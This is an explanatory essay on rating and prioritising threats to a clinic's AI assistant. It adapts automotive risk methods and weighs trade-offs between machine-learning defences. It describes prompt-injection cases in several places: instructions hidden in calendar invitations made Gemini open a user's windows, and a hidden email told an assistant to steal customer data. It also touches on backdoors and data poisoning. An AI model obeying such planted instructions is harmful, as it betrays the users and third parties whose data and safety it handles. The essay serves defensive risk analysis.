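The hidden instruction in the patient's letter damages five of the clinics' objectives, so the people responsible for those objectives would learn very little from a single rating of "high". The medical director needs to know how badly a patient could be hurt, and the finance director needs to know what the attack might cost. But the clinics have one budget, so somebody also has to decide whether to address this threat before an outage or a misfiled message. Car makers faced the same problem once vehicles had internet connections, because an attack on a car can injure people as well as expose their data.

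### The car industry's four impacts

The standard ISO/SAE 21434, published in August 2021, describes how car makers should carry out a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (Abouelnaga and Jakobs, 2023) explains that analysts rate the harm to road users separately for safety, finance, operations and privacy, each as negligible, moderate, major or severe. A company may add other impact categories if it can justify them. The analysts also rate the attack's feasibility, from very low to high, and use a table to combine impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5.

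Marques, Villela and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis*, work through the standard's example of a headlamp system. Each risk rating combines a letter for the kind of harm with a number for the level of risk. In one scenario, an attacker gets into the navigation unit over Bluetooth and sends a false signal that turns the headlamps off at night, and the car hits a tree. The safety impact is severe and the feasibility medium, so the risk is "S:4". In another, an attacker floods the car's network with messages, which leaves the headlamps stuck on low beam. The operational impact is moderate and the feasibility low, so the risk is "O:2".

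The standard suggests three methods for rating feasibility but prescribes none. One adds up points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment an attacker would need. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, show how far the result depends on the analyst's assumptions. One attack they rated uses an electromagnetic pulse to disturb a chip while it checks its software. Its feasibility could get any of the four ratings, depending on whether someone had already published the technique and whether the attacker owned the car. For a major impact, the risk value ranged from 1 to 4.

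### A version for AI assistants

*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) adapts the standard to rate threats to people who use Google's Gemini assistants. Its attacks resemble the one on the clinics. The attacker sends a calendar invitation or an email with an instruction in its title. When the user asks about upcoming meetings, the assistant reads the title and follows the instruction. In one demonstration, the assistant opened the windows of the user's home after the user thanked it.

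They score the impact on the user in four categories.

| Impact | Finance | Operations | Safety | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | No loss | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Minor | Under $100 | Easy to reverse | Slight effect on mental health | Loss of data that is not sensitive |
| Moderate | Under $1,000 | Takes some effort to reverse | Marked effect on mental health, or a trivial physical effect such as lights going off | Attacker learns the user's town or neighbourhood |
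| Severe | Under $10,000 | Takes great effort to reverse | Physical effect that could lead to worse, such as an open window | Loss of important data, such as calendar events |
| Critical | Over $10,000 | Loss of a capability, such as an account | Danger to life | Loss of emails or passwords, or live recording of the user |

The threat's impact is the highest of the four scores. Its likelihood is the mean of six factors, each scored from 0 to 3, with higher scores for easier attacks.

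| Factor | 3 points | 2 points | 1 point | 0 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Laptop or phone | Server or specialist radio | Cluster of graphics processors | Restricted tools, such as advanced spyware |
| Expertise | Layperson | Computing graduate | AI specialist with a doctorate | Team of data scientists |
| Window of opportunity | Any time | Often | About once a month | About once a year |
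| Knowledge | Public information | User's email address | User's password | How the assistant works internally |
| Preparation | Under a day | Under a week | Under a month | Under a year |
| User interaction | None | Routine | Unusual | Extensive |

A mean below 0.6 counts as Very Unlikely, below 1.2 as Unlikely, below 1.8 as Moderately Likely and below 2.4 as Likely. A mean of 2.4 or higher is Very Likely. The last step is to look up the risk.

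| Likelihood | Negligible | Minor | Moderate | Severe | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very Likely | Low | Medium | High | Very High | Critical |
| Likely | Low | Medium | High | High | Very High |
| Moderately Likely | Very Low | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Unlikely | Very Low | Very Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Very Unlikely | Very Low | Very Low | Very Low | Low | Low |

Nassi and colleagues rated 14 attack scenarios. They judged almost all of them Very Likely, because a computing graduate with a laptop and the victim's email address could prepare one in less than a day. Four were Critical: streaming video of the user, opening the windows, stealing emails, and spreading a worm by email. Two were Very High, four High, three Medium and one Low. The paper reports that 73 per cent of the threats posed a High to Critical risk, but its list gives ten out of 14, or 71 per cent.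 The Low rating, for disinformation, also looks like a mistake, since the text gives that threat a Minor impact, which would make it Medium according to the table.

The researchers then rated the threats again, assuming developers had added protections such as asking the user to confirm actions prompted by outside data and preventing one AI agent from launching another. Every risk fell to between Very Low and Medium. An attacker would now need AI expertise, a cluster of processors, inside knowledge and months of preparation, which lowers the mean score to 7/6, or about 1.17, just under the 1.2 boundary for Unlikely. If the preparation took weeks instead of months, the mean would be 8/6 and six of the threats would go back up to High. The lower ratings are the researchers' estimates. Google told them that it had deployed defences, some of them different from those in the paper, and had rerun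 the original attacks in its own tests.

The clinics could not use the Gemini scheme unchanged. Its dollar thresholds suit a private individual, but a group of clinics might spend $10,000 on overtime after one bad week, so nearly every business loss would be Critical. HEAVENS, an automotive method that Abouelnaga and Jakobs describe, avoids this by rating a loss as tolerable, substantial or a danger to the organisation's existence. But a patient's loss of $900 to a fraudster would not register on that scale, so the clinics need one scale for their own money and another for their patients'. The Gemini scheme also does not account for how many people an attack affects, so it rates the theft of one person's emails as Critical, the same as the theft of ten thousand people's.

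Averaging the likelihood factors causes a different problem, because a high mean can hide a factor that makes an attack unlikely. Suppose an attack scores 3, the maximum, on five factors but 0 on the sixth because it requires knowledge that only three of the supplier's engineers have. The mean is 15/6, or 2.5, so its rating is Very Likely. An analyst should check whether any factor is zero before relying on the average.

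### Ranking three of the clinics' threats

The clinics score three threats from 0 (negligible) to 4 (critical), using scales they have rewritten for their own size. The scores are invented.

| Threat | Safety | Privacy | Finance | Operations | Sum | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker steals another patient's record | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 4 |
| The assistant sorts an urgent message as routine | 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 4 |
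| The assistant is out of action for a day | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 3 |

If the clinics add up the scores, the theft ranks first, the outage second and the mis-sorted message last, even though only the mis-sorted message is likely to kill someone. Adding the scores gives one step of inconvenience the same weight as one step of injury. It can also count the same harm twice, because much of the financial damage from a theft follows from the damage to privacy.

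Rating each threat by its highest score ranks the theft equal to mis-sorting, with the outage below both. Many small harms can no longer add up to outweigh a death, but this method discards most of the information in the individual scores. For example, the theft would still score 4 even if the clinics removed its entire financial impact.

Ranking the threats by safety, and using the other scores only to break ties, puts mis-sorting first, the outage second and the theft third. Many people would accept putting mis-sorting first. Ranking the outage above the theft is harder to defend, because it relies on a one-point difference in safety and ignores a four-point difference in privacy.

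HEAVENS uses a weighted sum. It gives each impact a value of 0, 1, 10 or 100, multiplies safety and finance by ten, and divides by the largest possible total:

I = Σ wᵢIᵢ / (100 × Σ wᵢ).

With weights of 10, 10, 1 and 1, the divisor is 2,200. An attack that violated many people's privacy, with wide press coverage but no other harm, would score 100/2,200, or about 0.045. Scores from 0.01 to 0.05 are moderate in HEAVENS, so even the worst privacy violation on its scale can't be rated above moderate, the second-lowest of four levels, unless it also does other damage. In *ACTISM* (2024), a study of security modelling for cars, a threat with a medium privacy impact similarly receives a low overall rating. The weights may suit a car, where most of the danger is physical, but they would be wrong for a clinic.

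EVITA, an older automotive method, reports a separate risk for each category instead of combining them. Separate risks fit the clinics best because each objective has its own owner. EVITA also considers controllability, meaning how easily the driver could still prevent an accident. The clinics' equivalent would be the chance that a nurse or the patient notices the mistake in time.

The clinics still need to decide which threats to address first. They could keep all four scores visible, rank each threat by its highest score, and use safety to break ties, which would put mis-sorting first, the theft second and the outage third. Like the others, this rule is a value judgement, so the clinics' directors should choose it before they see which projects it would put first.

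### Rating the theft again after each measure

The clinics score the theft's likelihood so that they can place it in the published risk table. The attacker needs an ordinary computer (3), a graduate's computing skills (2) and another patient's name, which is easy to find out (3). He can send the letter whenever he likes (3), needs less than a day to prepare (3), and relies on a nurse pressing send, which is routine (2). The mean score is about 2.67, which rates as Very Likely. With a privacy impact of 4, the risk is Critical.

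Suppose the clinics install a filter that strips out invisible text and flags anything that reads like an instruction. Getting past it would take an AI specialist (1) who knows how the filter works (0) and has several days to prepare (2). The total drops to 11 and the mean to 11/6, or about 1.83. The theft is now Likely and the risk Very High, only one step lower.

The clinics then check each sender's identity and limit the assistant to that person's record. A hidden instruction could extract little more than a list of appointments already taken, so the privacy and finance scores fall to 1. All four impacts are now Minor, and the risk is Medium.

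In the table, a Minor impact gets a Medium rating whether the attack is Likely or Very Likely, so the access limit alone would have brought the theft to Medium. The filter has no effect on the final rating. It might still be worth having, since it would also stop hidden text from making false bookings, but the clinics couldn't tell that from this threat's rating.

Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues (2026), in *MATRA*, also found that limits on what an assistant can do lowered the risk most. They rated OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, as used by a software developer who runs a booking service. In their scenario, a customer emails the assistant hidden instructions to steal other customers' data. Blocking network access for the commands the assistant runs left the risk at 9, the top score, because the assistant could still send the data out by email or inside a web link. Restricting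 whom it could email and removing suspicious links from its replies reduced the risk to 3, although the hidden instructions were as likely to work as before. These scores are expert ratings of a design, so they illustrate the reasoning but don't measure how well the controls work.

### Comparing attacks with accidents

The six likelihood factors, which include the equipment and expertise an attack requires, don't apply to a mis-sorted message because it is an accident. Its likelihood is better expressed as a frequency. The clinics receive 40 urgent messages a day, or 14,600 a year, so if the assistant sorts one in 2,000 of them as routine, this happens about seven times a year. The theft's score of 16/6 measures how easy the attack is, regardless of how often anyone attempts it.

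Van hamme and colleagues rate attacks and accidents with the same scheme. They compare an attacker's capability with the skill the attack requires, and they estimate how likely an accident is to arise by itself. They then adjust for existing protections and rate each threat low, moderate or high. In one accident, the developer makes a routine request and the assistant writes a database command to change one booking. The command leaves out the condition that limits it to that booking, so it corrupts the others too. Giving the assistant read-only access to the database cut this risk from 6 to 3.

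A shared scale ensures that accidents are listed, but it doesn't make their likelihood directly comparable to that of attacks. A "high" rating could mean that a skilled attacker would probably succeed if he tried, or that a mistake happens every week. To compare the two, the clinics have to estimate how many attacks to expect each year.

The clinics have no data on how often they will receive a letter designed to steal a record. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) recommends estimating within broad bands, such as powers of ten, when data are scarce, and writing down the assumptions behind each band. The clinics might guess that they will receive between one such letter in ten years and ten a year. The rate of mis-sorted messages, seven a year, falls within that range, so the clinics can't say which threat is more frequent.

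Not every failure hurts someone. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, separates the failure from the harm by building on an existing formula, which in simplified form is

expected loss = P(F) × P(H | F) × E(S | H).

Here F is a failure, H is harm that occurs despite the protections, and S is how severe the harm is. Suppose a person looks at every message within four hours, so that only one mis-sorted patient in 20 comes to harm. The clinics should then expect 7.3/20, or about 0.37, injuries a year, which is one every two to three years. They can halve that number by halving either the number of mis-sorted messages or the share of mis-sorted patients who come to harm.

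Analysts also need to combine the causes of accidents differently from those of attacks. When several attacks lead to the same loss, ISO/SAE 21434 suggests using the rating of the easiest, which is reasonable because an attacker can choose. The frequencies of accidental causes add up, so if poor translation, old records and misleading attachments each cause two mis-sorted messages a year, the total is six. An analyst who recorded only the largest cause would report two. Fixing the translation would prevent two failures a year, whereas an attacker whose easiest attack is blocked may switch to the next easiest.

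### Whether impact should set the priority

Microsoft advises against multiplying impact by likelihood. It argues that the method fails for very large systems, where a one-in-a-million event can happen thousands of times a day, and that it gives false comfort by letting teams dismiss severe risks as unlikely. It would prioritize threats by impact and use likelihood to choose the response. People can review rare, severe failures one at a time, but frequent ones need automatic controls.

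This argument multiplies probability by usage. A one-in-a-million failure happens thousands of times a day only if the system has billions of interactions a day. The teams that Microsoft has in mind have left out usage. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a 2026 proposal for insuring AI agents, includes it by calculating expected loss as severity times probability times usage. At the clinics, a one-in-a-million failure happens only about once in 500 days.

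Impact alone also can't rank threats of equal impact. A fault that might kill seven patients a year and one that might kill one patient in a thousand years would both score 4. Frequent small harms would also never reach the top of the list. If the assistant's bookings made 200 callers a day wait ten minutes longer on the phone, the callers would lose more than 33 hours a day in total, but each wait would score at most 1 for impact.

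Multiplication has limits too. It treats a disaster that kills a hundred people once a century as equal to one death a year, even though the clinics might not survive the disaster. It also requires measurable harms, and there is no unit for the humiliation of a patient whose family reads about her pregnancy. *R-BED* restricts its formula to categories with a real unit, such as money, hours of outage or people affected, and does not claim that non-monetary harms can be priced.

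A compromise is to give severity extra weight. *Optimizing Ethical Risk Reduction for Medical Intelligent Systems with Constraint Programming* (2025) compares several formulas for medical AI, including a quadratic one in which severe harm counts heavily even if it is only moderately likely. But nobody can derive the right weight from data.

Microsoft's advice is therefore most useful where likelihood is a guess, as it is for the theft. A threat with Critical impact shouldn't rank lower because of an estimate that could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. Where the clinics have counts, as they soon will for mis-sorted messages and outages, they should multiply likelihood by impact separately for each category and use the results to compare measures that address the same harm.

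### Faults in risk tables

Impact scores are ordinal, so they rank impacts without showing how far apart they are. A safety score of 4 is worse than a 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) discusses 24 problems with risk tables, many of which follow from doing arithmetic on such scores. Krisper asks what "high risk" times "moderate impact" could mean. Replacing the words with 3 and 2 gives 6, but the result is no more meaningful.

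*PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), which deals with a form of radiotherapy, acknowledges this weakness in its own method. The method multiplies ratings for how severe a failure is, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect, and the report warns that a larger product does not necessarily mean a higher risk. On scales from 1 to 10, a rare but deadly failure could score 10 × 1 × 5 = 50, the same as a less serious failure that occurs slightly more often (5 × 2 × 5).

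A table can even rank two risks in the wrong order. In an example Krisper retells, based on an American military standard, one leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both count as frequent, but the table rates the first leak medium, because each spill is negligible, and the second high. Over a week, though, the first leak loses 52.5 pounds and the second loses ten. Krisper adds that tables may do worse than chance when severe events tend to be rare and mild ones common, as is probably the case for most of what goes wrong at the clinics.

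Tables also group very different losses together and separate threats that differ only slightly. In the Gemini scheme, losses of $11,000 and $11 million are both Critical, while a change from 7/6 to 8/6 can move a threat from Medium to High. Two careful teams may also rate the same threat differently. Using data from a public catalogue of attacks, Marques and colleagues rated the risk of the headlamp attack at 3, while the standard's example rates it at 4.

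Krisper concludes that analysts should replace tables with ranges of real quantities. A computer can draw thousands of combinations from those ranges and plot how likely the year's losses are to exceed any given amount, which would show the clinics the rare disasters that an average hides. Krisper's research group is developing a tool of this kind, so he has a stake in the argument, but the faults he describes are real. It is less clear where the numbers would come from. For the theft, the clinics would have to guess, and a smooth curve might make the guess look more reliable than it is.

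Tables are still used partly because they are quick. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), some AI developers include basic ones in their safety frameworks. The clinics can reasonably use a table to sort a hundred threats in an afternoon if they record the reason for each score and work out real frequencies for any threat near a boundary or the top.

### Legal breaches as costs or limits

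None of the four categories is called compliance, so the clinics have to decide where a breach of law belongs. They could treat it as a kind of impact. Van hamme and colleagues rated the theft of customer data as high-impact because of its regulatory consequences, and HEAVENS allows a category for breaches of legislation.

Adding that legal category to HEAVENS can lower a threat's rating even though the danger to the patient hasn't changed. Without the category, a threat to life with no other impact scores 1,000/2,200, or 0.455, just above the 0.45 boundary for severe. Adding the category with a weight of 1 raises the divisor to 2,300. If the threat breaks no law, its score then falls to 0.435 and its rating drops from severe to major.

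A more serious objection to treating the law as a cost is that breaking it can then look worthwhile. Suppose that skipping a required assessment would save the clinics €20,000, the fine is €50,000, and they have a one-in-ten chance of being caught. The expected fine is €5,000, so they would save €15,000 on average by breaking the law. The clinics should count fines and legal fees under finance, because these are real losses, but an expected saving doesn't make it permissible to break the law. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some regulatory regimes define unacceptable risks explicitly and attach legal consequences to them.

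Still, much of the law requires judgement. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, point out that the Act defines risk as a combination of probability and severity but gives no method for combining them. In their reading, the Act weighs harm against a system's purpose and the burden of regulation, and puts severity first. Even its prohibitions reflect this weighing. It bans systems that infer emotions at work, for example, but allows them for medical or safety reasons. Lawmakers have already made that trade-off, and a company can't redo it in its own favour. But where the law requires protection that fits the risk, as the GDPR's security rule does, the clinics need their ratings to work out what they must do.

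The compliance manager should therefore ask of each threat whether the law forbids the clinics from running the system with this risk. If it does, they must change the system or leave it switched off, regardless of the ratings in the table. If the answer depends on how large the risk is, the ratings become evidence, and someone may be tempted to adjust them. Gasiola and colleagues call this "risk hacking" and warn that it could let companies put their systems in too low a class. An owner at the clinics could do this by lowering one likelihood factor by one point. To make this harder, the clinics should set their scales and boundaries before they rate anything, and have someone other than the owner check the scores.

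Hard limits can override the ranking in the same way. The theft breaches the clinics' second objective as long as the assistant can open any record other than the sender's, so the clinics must fix it before launch even if its rating falls to Medium. The first objective allows about 15 late readings a year, so mis-sorting one urgent message in 2,000 is within its limit, but this still affects seven patients a year, which is a good reason to spend money on reducing it further. The outage breaks no hard limit, so work on it has to compete for whatever is left in the budget.

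## Checking whether a protection for one objective weakens another

The clinics have now ranked their threats and listed measures to deal with them. Every measure changes the assistant, its data or the staff's routine, and any such change can weaken an objective that was previously met. Teams easily overlook this because they tend to choose measures one threat at a time. *The Right Tool for the Job* (Bellemans, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers used three published methods to choose privacy technologies for a driverless taxi service. Each method handled the threats in isolation, although a technology that removes one threat can introduce another.

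### Marking measures against objectives

The check starts with a grid that has a row for each measure and a column for each objective. In each cell, the analyst enters one of four relations that Piètre-Cambacédès and Bouissou described in 2010 for safety and security: the measure helps the objective, harms it, has no effect on it (independence), or helps it only if something else works (conditional dependency). If nobody is sure, the analyst writes "doubtful" and the reason.

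| Measure | 1. Urgent messages get quick attention | 2. Records stay with people entitled to see them | 5. People who phone keep fair access | 7. The assistant saves staff time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check each sender's identity | Harms: some patients in pain give up | Helps | Doubtful: patients who can't log in will phone | Harms: staff reset passwords |
| Let the assistant open only the sender's record | Doubtful: a parent may write about a child | Depends on the identity check | Independent | Independent |
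| Reserve appointments for emergencies | Helps | Independent | Doubtful: fewer ordinary appointments remain | Independent |
| Stop old record entries from lowering urgency | Doubtful: false alarms may bury real emergencies | Independent | Independent | Harms: staff review more messages |

Each objective's owner should fill in the column for that objective, because the person who proposed a measure has an incentive to overlook its harms. A cell marked "independent" also needs a written reason, because nobody will look at it again. Ten measures and eight objectives make 80 cells, which take less than three hours to fill in at two minutes each.

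The clinics need to test the doubtful cells by checking whether the objective meets its threshold with and without the protection. For example, they could run the new urgency rule on a month of old messages and see how long the urgent queue would have grown.

*From antagonisms to synergies*, a systematic review, found that researchers study harmful relations between safety and security far more than helpful ones, and the effect of security on safety far more than the reverse. Because the literature gives less attention to how safety affects security, the clinics should also look for safety measures that weaken security, such as an emergency button that skips the identity check. *Towards the Resolution of Safety and Security Conflicts*, by Menon and Vidalis, arranges common conflicts by stage of development and deployment, which is a reason to go through the grid again before launch.

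In some systems, engineers can calculate how risks combine. *Safety and Security Interactions Modeling Using the BDMP Formalism* uses a mathematical model of a pipeline to rank the routes to a safety failure, whether accidental or malicious. Nobody can diagram a trained AI model this way, because its behaviour depends on a huge number of parameters that training adjusts together. People can predict by common sense that a login page will put off some patients, but not that hardening a model against attack will expose the people whose data trained it.

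### What protections change inside a model

Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of defences for machine learning, conjecture that overfitting and memorisation explain why a defence against one risk can affect others. They suggest that defences change how much a model overfits or memorises its training data, or rely on it doing so, and that many other risks also depend on overfitting and memorisation.

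A model overfits if it does well on its training data but worse on new data. The measure is

overfitting = average error on new data − average error on training data.

Memorisation concerns a single record i:

mem(i) = P(right answer on i, trained with i) − P(right answer on i, trained without i).

Suppose a patient describes a heart attack as "an elephant sitting on my shirt". If models trained with her message rank it correctly 95 per cent of the time, and models trained without it only 20 per cent, then mem is the difference, 0.75. Rare and mislabelled records tend to have high values because the model can't learn how to handle them from the rest of the data. A model can memorise without overfitting. Language models, for example, overfit little but can reproduce passages of their training data word for word, especially passages that occur more than once.

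Several factors influence both the defence and the risk, including the amount of training data, the number of rare records, the size of the model, and how differently the model behaves on training records and other records. To predict a side effect, the analyst looks up how the defence changes each factor and how that factor affects the risk. The defence probably increases the risk if it changes a factor in the direction that raises the risk, and probably reduces the risk if it changes the factor in the opposite direction. When the factors lead to different predictions, an expert decides which factor matters most, and an experiment has to confirm the prediction.

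### Hardening a model can expose its training data

Adversarial training protects a model against evasion, in which an attacker makes small changes to an input to get a wrong answer. Someone might misspell a few words, for instance, so that a request for a repeat prescription ranks as urgent. During training, the developers search for the most damaging small change d to each example and teach the model to answer correctly anyway. They look for the settings θ that minimise

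(1/n) Σ max L(θ, xᵢ + d, yᵢ),

where xᵢ is an example, yᵢ its right answer and L the model's error, and the maximum covers every d up to a set size.

In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data. The answer can matter even if the attacker already has the record. If one of the clinics trained a model only on messages from people with an addiction, anyone who could show that a man's message was in the training data would know that he was a patient.

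Adversarial training can make it easier for an attacker to tell which records a model was trained on. The model has to get each training example right along with all the slightly altered versions around it. Each example therefore has more influence on the model, and the model's behaviour differs more between examples it has seen and those it has not. Song, Shokri and Mittal tested six defences against evasion in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (2019). They measured the attacker's advantage, which is the share of training records correctly identified minus the share of other records mistaken for training records. The defences increased this advantage to as much as 4.5 times its original level. For example, an attacker who previously picked out 55 per cent of training records and 45 per cent of others, an advantage of 0.10, might then pick out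 72.5 and 27.5 per cent, an advantage of 0.45.

Later work, which Duddu and colleagues review, proved that more training data reduces this leak and found that larger models make it worse. The survey's method needs an expert to weigh the factors it lists. In its tables, adversarial training and membership inference share six factors. Four suggest that the defence reduces the risk and two that it increases it, so a simple vote would give the wrong answer. To predict the effect correctly, the analyst must give most weight to the difference between the model's behaviour on training records and on other records, which membership inference exploits directly.

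Adversarial training also makes models less accurate on ordinary inputs, and Qi and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to get the best worst-case and the best average performance at once. Hardening a model against attackers can even make it worse at handling natural changes in its inputs. *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) gives figures for two image classifiers. One sorts clothing into ten types, and the other judges whether a person is under 30.

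| Classifier | Training | Ordinary images right | Manipulated images right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Ordinary | 91.0% | 8.0% |
| Clothing | Adversarial | 86.9% | 76.6% |
| Faces | Ordinary | 80.3% | 0.0% |
| Faces | Adversarial | 73.4% | 37.4% |

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. The clothing classifier loses about 4 points of accuracy on ordinary images and gains about 69 on manipulated ones, so it makes fewer mistakes overall only if more than 5.6 per cent of its inputs are attacks. For the faces, the threshold is nearly 16 per cent. If the clinics' model behaved like the clothing classifier, it would make fewer mistakes overall only if the clinics received at least 111 manipulated messages a day. This calculation counts all mistakes equally, although an attacker will aim for the most harmful ones. But the clinics can protect the calendar in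 other ways that don't make the ranking less accurate for honest patients, such as limiting each message to one booking.

### Differential privacy and small groups

Differential privacy is the main defence against membership inference. It limits how much any single record can affect the result of training. Let D and D′ be two sets of training data that differ in one record, M the training procedure, and O any set of possible results. M is differentially private if

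Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ

for every such pair and every O. The number ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means stronger protection. The number δ, usually tiny, allows for rare exceptions. Developers normally achieve this by capping the influence of each record at every step of training and adding random noise.

The formula leads directly to a limit on membership inference. If O is the set of models that would make the attacker say "this record was in the data", then

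share of training records identified ≤ e^ε × share of other records wrongly picked out + δ.

Duddu and colleagues trained their clothing classifier with a privacy budget of ε = 1.36 and their face classifier with ε = 2.89. The limit on an attacker's success scales with e^ε, which is 3.9 for the clothing classifier and 18 for the face classifier. An attacker who accepts a 1 per cent false-positive rate could therefore identify at most about 4 per cent of the clothing records and 18 per cent of the faces. Accuracy on ordinary images fell from 91.0 to 86.8 per cent for clothing and from 80.3 to 74.1 per cent for faces.

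Differential privacy reduces accuracy most for people with unusual data. Its capping and noise hide patterns that the model could learn from only a few records, and those records may be all it has from a small group. In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov (2019) trained a model to tell men's faces from women's. It was less accurate for Black people than for white people, and differential privacy widened the gap. Duddu and colleagues add in their survey that smaller privacy budgets increase such gaps, and that records from rare classes also get weaker privacy protection.

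Other researchers have since reduced the gap by varying the cap or by adding a fairness requirement to the training objective. Theoretical work rules out a yes-or-no classifier that is private, fair and highly accurate at once, which suggests that they can't remove the conflict entirely. Differential privacy can also make evasion easier because it leaves training records closer to the boundary between two answers, although one study found that suitable settings made a model harder to fool.

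### Explanations that leak

Suppose the nurses want the assistant to show why it ranked a message as urgent, so that they can catch its mistakes. It could do this by highlighting the words that mattered most. These highlights tend to fit training records better than new ones, which gives an attacker another clue about whether a record was in the training data.

Another kind of explanation shows the training examples that most influenced the answer. At the clinics, this could mean a note saying that the message resembles one from last March, followed by that message's text. The note would directly disclose another patient's words. Duddu and colleagues report that such explanations can let an attacker reconstruct training records perfectly, especially unusual ones. A third kind tells the user what would have to change for a different result, and an attacker can use these explanations to copy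 the model with fewer queries.

How much this matters depends on who sees the explanation. Highlighted words on a nurse's screen reveal little, because she can already read the message. If an automatic reply included the same highlights, an outsider could send hundreds of test messages and compare the results. Explanations are also a less reliable check on fairness than they appear, because their quality can vary between groups.

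### Protections that cancel each other

A defence can weaken something it was never meant to protect, and it can also cancel another defence. Many model owners use a watermark, a hidden pattern that makes the model give a chosen answer, to recognise stolen copies. A watermark works the same way as an attacker's backdoor, so if the owner later cleans the model to remove backdoors, the cleaning removes the watermark too.

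Practitioners had a simple rule for avoiding such clashes, which was to apply the defences at different stages: before, during or after training. The watermark shows that this isn't enough. Duddu and colleagues replaced it with a procedure called Def\Con:

1. Do both defences act at the same stage? If not, go to question 3.
2. Does the later defence change the whole model or all of the data? If so, it overrides the earlier one and they conflict. If it changes only a few records or answers, or nothing at all, they are compatible.
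3. Does the earlier defence rely on a weakness, as a watermark relies on a backdoor? If not, they are compatible.
4. Does the later defence remove that weakness, even as a side effect? If so, they conflict. If not, they are compatible.

For more than two defences, the user checks them in pairs and tries different orders within each stage.

The researchers scored both methods by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of compatible pairs and the share of conflicting pairs that a method identifies correctly. On eight pairs with results from earlier studies, Def\Con correctly identified four of the five compatible pairs and all three conflicts, scoring 90 per cent. The simple rule also identified four compatible pairs but missed every conflict, scoring 40 per cent. The test was easy for Def\Con because its designers had refined it on the same literature.

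They then ran experiments on 30 new pairs. Def\Con correctly predicted all 22 compatible pairs and five of the eight conflicts, for a balanced accuracy of 81 per cent, against 36 per cent for the simple rule. (The paper reports 18 correct predictions for the simple rule, but its own counts add up to 16.) Def\Con's score rose to 86 per cent when new settings for one pair removed a conflict it had failed to predict. The simple rule is a weak baseline, because always answering "compatible" would score 50 per cent.

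Def\Con made three mistakes, and in each it called a pair of defences compatible when they conflicted, which is the more dangerous kind of error. These were 12 per cent of the 25 pairs it approved. In one of them, the researchers applied adversarial training and then removed parts of the model to get rid of backdoors. Accuracy on manipulated clothing images dropped from 76.6 to 46.0 per cent, and on manipulated faces from 37.4 per cent to zero. The researchers suspect that the same parts of the model held both the backdoor and the resistance to attack. Def\Con can therefore save a team from trying combinations that won't work, but the team still has to test the pairs that Def\Con approves.

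All 38 pairs involved classifiers, and the new experiments used only the two image collections. The researchers left out ten pairs in which both defences act during training, a case in which Def\Con always predicts a conflict, and left language models to future work. The procedure also doesn't estimate how large a conflict is. Aalto SSG's *Deployment Concerns for ML Systems* (2026), an overview by the research group behind these studies, mentions Amulet, a free software library for testing side effects directly.

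### Evidence on language models

More recent work on language models has tested the attack and the defence separately. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran powerful membership attacks on models with up to a billion parameters. The attacks worked, but in practical conditions they had less than a 70 per cent chance of ranking a random training record above a random outside record, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. These models were trained on enormous text collections, so each passage had little influence. A company that adapts a model to a few thousand of its own documents has less reason to assume that attacks would be this limited.

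Also in 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters, trained from the start with differential privacy. The privacy budget was at most 2 for each passage of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words). Google judged the model about as useful as non-private models from five years earlier. That is a much larger loss than the image classifiers' few points of accuracy, though a model may lose less if it is trained normally and then adapted with differential privacy.

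Neither result shows whether a defence for a language model weakens another objective, so the image experiments can only suggest effects to test for in language models. Bellemans and colleagues conclude that knowledge of privacy threats and knowledge of measures for generative AI have developed separately, and that nothing yet connects the two in enough detail. They also point out that many defences are available only to whoever controls the training. A company that uses a model through a supplier's interface cannot train it with differential privacy, even if that would be suitable.

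### Attackers who combine attacks

Attackers can also exploit side effects. *SoK* (Duddu, He and colleagues, 2026) studies collusion, in which one attacker uses the results of an attack to strengthen another attacker's. In one example, an attacker sends a model thousands of queries to find one input that fools it, and would normally discard the other answers. Someone who wants to copy the model could use those answers, so the two could share the cost of the queries or trade the data.

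The researchers found 28 papers in which tampering with the training data helped a later attack, and 12 in which one attack on a finished model helped another. For instance, an attacker who plants suitable records can make a model memorise more, which makes membership inference easier. To predict new combinations, the analyst checks whether the first attack changes something the second needs, such as knowledge of the training data or a working copy of the model.

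Aalto SSG reports that tests of five new combinations supported the predictions. One prediction was that tampering would not help someone copy a model, because the copy would learn the planted rare records badly. The method is less informative about attacks on finished models. It predicts that each of the six attacks can help each of the other five, so an analyst can't use it to decide which of the 30 ordered pairs to worry about first.

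Collusion mainly affects the ratings. The clinics scored each attack's likelihood partly by the knowledge it requires, assuming that attackers had to acquire that knowledge themselves. If an attacker can buy it, the attack is easier and its likelihood score is too low. For each attack in the register, the analyst should therefore consider whether another attacker could use its results and, if so, rate that attacker's attack again as if he already had them.

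### Fine-tuning the clinics' model

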